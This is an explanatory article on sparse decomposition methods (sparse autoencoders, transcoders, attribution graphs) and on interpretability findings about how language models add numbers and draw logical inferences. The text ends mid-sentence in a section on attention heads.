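# Sparse decomposition of language models and the study of mathematical and logical reasoning

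## What sparse decomposition is and what it is asked to explain

Sparse decomposition describes the internal activity of a neural network as a short list of active components, chosen from a very large learned dictionary. Researchers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers set by training rather than by engineers. The components are called features. One feature might be active on French text, another on surnames, and another on numbers that end in 6. Researchers hope to use the features active at a given moment to say something true about what the model is computing.

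Sparse decomposition belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Mathematics and logic are good subjects for testing it because answers are right or wrong, people already know several ways of reaching them, and researchers can compare the steps a model writes out with its internal computation. Researchers want to know whether the features they find take part in real reasoning or only accompany text that looks like reasoning, and whether finding them makes models perform better or easier to trust.

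### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short groups of digits. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector for "is" in "seven times eight is" can hold information about "seven". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then transforms each token's vector separately.

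Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to the vector already there:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the input and repeats the process.

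An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer for one token. Activations are what sparse decomposition takes apart.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP block is made up of neurons, usually several thousand per layer, each of which produces one number per token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to interpret a model one neuron at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons are easier to interpret at their highest activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found them about as readable as learned features.

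The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each feature one of these directions, but then when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this interference, and use tiny artificial networks to show when representing extra features is worth it. They made one network represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was rarely active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference seldom does harm. The researchers said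 it was very unclear how far this carries over to full-sized models.

Bricken and colleagues tried building networks without superposition, but found that neurons can remain polysemantic even then. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common situations A, B, C and D each call for a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts the next token with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. The alternative is to let the network mix its features and separate them afterwards.

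### Sparse autoencoders

The starting assumption is that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, $x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where only a few of the weights $z_i$ differ from zero on any one token. Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns them from millions or billions of recorded activations, while the language model itself stays fixed. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has two parts:

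$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its strength. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

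$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activation through its many components without disentangling it.

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features for close study, and into as many as 131,072 in other runs. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Training uses no information about what the features mean. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label for it, so the label is always a hypothesis.

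The L1 penalty has a side effect. Take an activation that consists of one feature at strength 3. Reporting strength $z$ costs $(3 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$, so the autoencoder does best when it reports too little. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their TopK variant keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets all others to zero,

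$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

which also lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, where before it took trial and error with $\lambda$.

### A worked example

The smallest space that can show all this is a plane. In this example, the plane contains three feature directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. According to Elhage, Hume and colleagues, this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and then applies ReLU, with no offsets.

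| True strengths | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, −3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 2.5, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the encoder recovers the feature's strength exactly. When two features are active at strength 3, each reduces the other by 1.5, so the encoder recovers both at half strength. If the second feature is weak, its recovered strength is zero.

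Better encoder weights would not fix this, because the three directions add up to zero. Any weights that give 1 on $d_1$ must give a total of −1 on the other two, so they cannot give 0 on both. Interference is less frequent when features are rarely active. If each feature is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one of the other two is also active only about 2 percent of the time. Interference is also weaker in higher dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, not ½. But real models have many features active at once, and their small interferences add up.

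### From activations to computation

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model. It leaves open how the model got from one set of features to the next, because an MLP with thousands of neurons stands in between. A transcoder addresses that gap. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and must match the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

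$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The gain is that influence becomes easy to compute. An earlier feature contributes to a later one, on the same token, its own strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The strength depends on the prompt. The dot product does not, and so it describes a connection that holds for the model in general.

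Researchers can train a separate transcoder for each layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does this for the Qwen-3 models, using 163,840 features per transcoder. Researchers can instead train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream but help to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Together, the features must match the outputs of every MLP in the model.

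A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several activations at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compute a single strength for each feature from all the layers together, then use a separate decoder direction for each layer to reconstruct that layer's activations. The layers may also belong to two different models, such as one model before and after a round of training. A feature whose decoder direction is long for one model and close to zero for the other may represent something that the training added or removed.

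With transcoders for every layer, researchers can build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which transcoders replace the MLPs and attention works as before. The copy needs to match the original's predictions but does so only in part. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that their largest replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50 percent of test prompts, which included only prompts where the original was right but not very confident. To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the copy by adding back the reconstruction errors as fixed quantities and freezing the attention patterns at their values in the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

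An attribution graph maps the patched copy's computation on that one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Each arrow's value is the strength of the earlier node times the weight of its connection to the later one, and the values of the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it fires. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the matching initials, which feed into one that promotes "DAG". A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold and losing 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information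 moved between tokens but not why attention moved it.

### Steering and ablation

Once features have directions, researchers can change them while the model runs. Most such edits fit one formula:

$$x' = x + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength the encoder finds and $z'_j$ is the strength the researcher wants. Steering means raising a feature above its natural level or pushing it down, ablation means setting it to zero, and patching means copying in the value the same feature had on a different prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses patching to trace how a model picks a name to complete a sentence. It also ablates a feature that fires on apostrophes. The token whose score then falls most is "s", as one would expect of a feature that helps to complete words like "let's".

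Ablating a feature subtracts the activation that the encoder computes for it, so if that value is too low, part of the feature remains. In the plane, with two features each active at strength 3, the encoder computes 1.5 for the first, and ablating it removes only half of its true strength. The encoder then computes exactly zero for that feature when it is run again. If the model's behavior doesn't change, an experimenter might conclude that the feature was unnecessary.

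### What counts as reasoning

The word covers at least three abilities in this literature, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

Calculating means working out a result, for example getting from 17 × 24 to 408. A model can do some of this in the single pass through its layers that produces one token, without writing out any steps.

Applying an inference rule means, for example, deriving "n is even" from "every multiple of 6 is even" and "n is a multiple of 6". The step requires no arithmetic and is just as valid with invented words in place of "multiple of 6" and "even". A model may reach the right conclusion because it has often read it, so a test of rule-following has to separate the form of an argument from its familiar content.

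Managing a long solution means planning an approach, checking intermediate results and backtracking when an approach fails, over hundreds or thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example in which a model works on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, squares both sides, arrives at a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the beginning. A feature that fires on that "wait" may be related to managing the solution or only to the word, and it is very unlikely to explain how the model squares an expression.

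### Reasoning models and their tests

A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. At first, researchers elicited these steps with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought by default, and there are two main ways to train them to do this.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, a program checked the final answer and whether the working was between the right markers. The procedure sampled 16 attempts per question and made the better-than-average ones more likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the working, yet the solutions grew longer during training. Verification and reflection also appeared, along with a sudden jump in the use of "wait". The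 DeepSeek-R1 model adds further stages, including training on example solutions, to make the text more readable.

Distillation trains one model on the written reasoning of another. *DeepSeek-R1* describes smaller models made this way, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set for those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models at about 800,000 samples. These distilled models did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning. Much of the interpretability work on reasoning uses them, and their small size makes them convenient to analyze. Their training affects how the results should be interpreted, because a distilled model learned to write "wait" by imitating another model's text and may or may not have also learned to do the checking that underlies the word.

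Three benchmarks recur:

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic each.
- MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of high-school competition problems.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest of 15 hard questions per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.

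DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. None of the three benchmarks is difficult for today's strongest models, but the small open models that researchers usually dissect can still improve on them. All three grade only the final answer, so a model can get full marks with faulty reasoning.

### What the evidence can show

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Most disagreements about reasoning features are about validation, and they turn on what kind of evidence is on the table. (Whether features are real units of the model or a convenient description is a separate dispute.)

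Correlation is the easiest evidence to collect. For example, a feature might fire more on worked solutions than on recipes, or a simple classifier trained on raw activations, called a probe, might separate correct steps from wrong ones. Such results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The feature might also be responding to vocabulary or layout, since solutions and recipes differ in these as well as in reasoning.

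Steering and ablation can show that changing a feature changes the output, but not which ability the feature serves. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed the three most active features in a distilled DeepSeek model while it was writing its chain of thought, at strengths from 10 percent up to full ablation. This consistently damaged the formatting of formulas and of the final boxed answer. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning and formatting share representations, but the result would look much the same if the features were mainly about formatting.

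Prediction is a harder test because the researcher has to say beforehand what the model will do. A researcher can use an attribution graph to predict which features should weaken when another feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such changes generally matched their graphs, with some deviations. Predicting behaviour on new prompts, including the model's mistakes, is harder still. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

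A decomposition is useful if it helps achieve a practical goal, such as raising a model's score on AIME or catching a wrong step before anyone relies on it. Usefulness is partly independent of accuracy. Steering a feature might raise scores because the model then writes longer solutions, and the gain would be real even if the feature's label were wrong. An accurate account of how a model adds two numbers may have no practical benefit. To show that a decomposition is useful, a study also needs to compare it with simpler ways of getting the same result, such as changing the prompt or training a probe on the raw activations.

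## Tracing how models do arithmetic

Two-digit addition is a convenient first test for an attribution graph because a model can do it in a single pass and most readers can compare the model's method with their own. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, using a replacement model with 30 million features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents the circuit, and Ameisen et al. give most of the technical detail.

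To add 36 and 59, most people learn at school to add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Claude 3.5 Haiku describes this method when asked how it got 95, but the graph of its computation shows several routes running in parallel.

### How the model reaches 95

Attention copies information about both numbers to the "=" token, where the routes begin.

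One route computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates a feature for adding something that ends in 9. That second feature feeds into what the researchers call a lookup table feature, _6 + _9, where the underscore stands for any digits. The lookup table feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5.

Another route estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision. The routes all feed into features for sums ending in 95, which promote the output "95".

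An estimate as rough as "near 92" is good enough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. The closest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Any estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the right number, so the model has no need for a separate carrying step. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by exactly ten. (This is a simplification. The features raise and lower the scores of many possible answers, and nothing in the model literally rounds.)

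### Operand plots

For arithmetic, operand plots are a better way to label features than reading sample passages. To make them, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 99, and recorded each feature's strength at the "=" token. Each plot shows one feature's strengths on a grid, with a along one axis and b along the other.

The shapes are easy to interpret. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" produces evenly spaced parallel stripes. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The _6 + _9 feature produces a lattice of isolated points. For sums in this range, the plot is a complete record of when the feature fires, so a wrong label is much less likely.

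The plots also raise the question of why the model has lookup table features at all, when it could have features that detect sums directly. Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that it couldn't do this in one step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

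Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each of the two numbers and fires when the total is positive. If it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, to detect sums of 5, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up the totals for both pairs of problems. Such a feature therefore cannot detect a sum in general. It can detect a narrow combination, such as a 6 with a 9, and features in later layers can then collect all the combinations that give the same last digit.

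### Interventions on the circuit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of one group of features at a time and watched how the others changed. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened while the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features on the two numbers weakened the size route without affecting the last-digit route.

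The graph therefore correctly predicted which route would change, but not which digit the model would output. Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. The researchers hold attention fixed during the tests, and Lindsey and colleagues explain that effects on features before the layer where the intervention ends are guaranteed to match the graph's direct connections. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, and by that standard the answers 98 and 91 are the best evidence that the two routes are separate.

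One prompt could be a special case, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at connection weights that do not depend on the prompt. Among features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most connections made sense given the operand plots of the two features they joined. Almost no features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Addition is one of the method's successes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

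### The same features in other text

The _6 + _9 feature also fires on text with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end minute, 45, of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for _9 + _9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

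This is stronger evidence than the feature's activity on sums, because the text contains nothing that looks like a sum and the edit still changes the last digit as arithmetic requires. The graph does not show how the model determines that it should add or which numbers to use.

Sometimes the result of an addition is only an intermediate step. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9" and also feed features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, push the model towards using 9 in the multiplication.

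### Numbers as angles

Other researchers have reached an account of addition without any sparse dictionary. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way three mid-sized models represent numbers. They describe the representation of a number $a$ as a generalised helix:

$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \dots\right]$$

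The matrix $C$ maps these coordinates into the activation space. The first coordinate grows with the number, and each cosine–sine pair goes once around a circle every $T$ numbers, where $T$ is 2, 5, 10 or 100. Representations built from such waves are called Fourier features.

To add two numbers in this form, a model can add their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so with a little noise it gives only a rough estimate of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method.

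The sparse and helix accounts differ on whether the model stores digits separately. The sparse account describes individual features, such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and a table of combinations, while the helix account describes one circle and one rotation. A sparse dictionary would probably contain the separate features in either case. If the ten last digits sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, two axes are enough to locate them, but feature strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary based on those axes needs four directions (left, right, up and down). Most digits then need two active features, with strengths that add up to as much as 1.4. A dictionary with one direction per digit rebuilds each digit from a single feature at strength 1. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training may split a circle into features that the model never uses as separate units.

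Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important periodic features may be artifacts. They also found important features that the waves do not describe, such as those for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, so the helix is probably incomplete.

Two papers from 2026 give more reason to treat a visible circle as weak evidence of how a particular model calculates. *Convergent Evolution* reports Fourier structure in the number representations of all the language models it examines, but a simple classifier can separate the relevant groups of numbers from these representations only with certain training data, architectures, tokenizers and optimizers. *Beyond the Readout* identifies the directions that change a model's answer when researchers swap activations between prompts, then measures how many of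 them lie along the circles. The directions closest to the circles account for most of the effect in Llama 3.1-8B, but only a minority of it in Gemma 4-12B-it.

At least one model seems to reuse this machinery. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by computing an ordinary base-10 sum and then converting it. If asked which month comes six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and map 14 to February. The study traces the sum to 28 neurons that write to Fourier features of different periods.

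### Heuristic neurons and digit circuits

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and argued that models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within some range or with a given remainder when divided by 5, and raises the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron reliably picks out the correct answer, but their combined effect gives it the highest score. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of pattern in their operand plots, and regard their circuit as a replication of this view that also shows how the heuristics feed into one another.

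Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, think the process is more orderly than a "bag". They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then copied those neurons' values from one problem into another. When they copied the values for the ones column from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the output became 573, the original answer with its last digit replaced by the 3 from 773. 347 is a single token in Llama 3 8B, so the model itself must separate the number into digits.

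The swaps often failed, however. In Llama 3 8B, they produced the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the ones digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds, and the rates were lower in the 70B version. The circuits are also large, and on average about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one of them.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits. In their check, a neuron that detects even results belonged to the ones-digit circuit, and one that detects results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds-digit circuit. The check was small and qualitative, but the idea seems plausible to the extent that detecting a range often amounts to detecting a leading digit. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an "algorithm". A collection of narrow rules will add correctly if it covers every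 case, so the practical question is whether it has gaps.

### What happens to the carry

The digit account and the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit imply different ways of handling carries. If the model adds each column separately, 36 + 59 gives an 8 in the tens place, and a further step must raise it to 9. If the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, the model doesn't need that step. The main experiments of Baeumel and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities because they excluded all problems with carries.

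Baeumel and colleagues also ran a smaller test with carries. They copied the ones-column neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the copied neurons changed the last digit but did not transfer the carry. They conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The result fits the Haiku circuit, in which suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

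Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and could read the carries almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32. However, the two numbers being added determine each carry, so a probe might recover it from a good estimate of their sum even if the model never uses it as a separate quantity.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a way to join the two pictures. They studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so at each digit it has to anticipate the carry from columns it has not yet written. They define a carry potential,

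$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the column after it, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1.

Their hypothesis is that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random noise and then rounds down. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the chance of an error is

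$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The best fit was $\sigma \approx 0.05$. At $\Phi = 1.51$ the predicted error rate is practically zero, while at $\Phi = 0.98$ it is about 34 percent. The observed errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the curve explained about 80 percent of the variation. Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer activations from one carry state towards another. The digit changed, and it took a smaller push when $\Phi$ was close to a boundary.

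Wen and colleagues also used probes to override digits that were inconsistent with the model's internal column sum and carry potential, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a variant of the test, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while supplying the true column sum gave only 90.5 percent, so the carry estimate is the weaker part. On this account, Qwen3-4B combines an exact local result with an approximate quantity, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. However, the evidence comes mainly from the final layer, and Wen and colleagues have not traced the circuit that produces the carry estimate.

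### From symbols to words and code

A model's accuracy at arithmetic can depend heavily on how the problem is written. Llama-3.2-1B gets 21 percent of multiplications right when they are written in symbols and 73 percent when they are written in Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether such models use different neurons for symbols, code and word problems. They identified the most influential neurons for each format in Llama-3-8B and kept those common to all three. Disabling these shared neurons damaged performance in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

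They then took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The shared circuit is well supported, at least for the late layers. It is harder to tell from the repair whether the circuit's state causes the failures, because the copied neurons come from a successful run and may simply carry over its answer. The original fault could lie earlier, for instance in how attention retrieves the numbers, which the study did not examine. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat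 across formats. For addition, 53.9 percent of the neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 percent.

### Automatic labels miss the mechanism

A researcher can spend one or two hours grouping and labelling the features in a single graph, so there is a strong incentive to automate the work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from sample texts and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into groups. For 97 of 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups included the unstated intermediate step (here, Texas).

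The same method mostly failed on addition. Patel and colleagues applied it to graphs from Gemma-2-2B for about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, then had a language model classify the names of the resulting groups.

| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Output of a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
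| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Yet the 1,885 groups scored well on standard interpretability measures. On a sample of 20 graphs, a language model given a group's description picked the member feature out of ten candidates 87 percent of the time, where chance is 10 percent. It identified the texts that activate a group 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Patel and colleagues infer that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a group can be coherent without explaining anything about how the model adds.

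One likely cause is the sample texts. Someone who saw the _6 + _9 feature only on citations and astronomical tables might well label it "numbers in tables". They would need the operand plot to see the addition. The pipeline also does not use the connections between features.

Another possible cause is that Gemma-2-2B, like other Gemma 2 models, writes numbers one digit at a time. After "114+405=", it only has to produce the first digit, 5. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons sensitive to the ones column at this point in the larger Gemma 2 9B. Some of the missing labels may therefore belong to a last-digit route that isn't active yet. Repeating the test on a model that writes the whole answer as one token would help distinguish the two explanations.

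### Errors in recent models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading models add when told to write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model working without tools, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the output. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the strongest models now.

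Two kinds of error account for 87.9 percent of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, and its tokenizer puts three digits in a full group. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In these cases the carry potential is within 0.1 of 1, where Wen and colleagues' noise model predicts errors.

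Newer models still make errors with a similar structure when counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count the items in long lists. Of gemini-3.7-flash's 47 wrong counts on lists of whole numbers, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so the last digit was still correct. Computing size and last digit separately would produce this pattern, but the study tested counting rather than arithmetic and did not examine the model's internals.

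Models appear to make different errors in multiplication than in addition. *Close enough?* (2026) tested versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on products of two- to four-digit numbers. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose, but the off-by-one pattern that Wen and colleagues found for addition did not hold in the lower columns, especially the tens.

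## Tracing how models draw logical inferences

In the arithmetic circuits, attention brings two numbers together and later steps combine them. A logic problem often contains facts and rules that have nothing to do with the question, so choosing what to bring together is much of the work. Here is an example:

- Rules: "A or B implies C" and "D implies E".
- Facts: A and D are true, while B is false.
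- Question: is C true?

A model must first find the rule that ends in C and ignore the one that ends in E. It must then look up the values of A and B, the variables on the left of the rule for C. Finally, it must apply the rule and state the result. C is true because A is true and "or" needs only one true variable. If A and B were both false, the right answer would be "undetermined", because the rule doesn't cover that case.

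In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) looked for these steps inside Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. They showed each model several solved examples and had it write a short proof, such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C is true." They analysed only the first letter of the proof. Choosing this letter correctly already requires finding the rule and checking the facts, and whenever a model got an "or" problem wrong, its first letter was wrong. Gemma-2-9B wrote about 83 percent of the "or" proofs correctly, and Mistral-7B about 70 percent.

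### Four groups of attention heads

Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. At every position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys at the same and earlier positions, then adds up the values according to how well they match:

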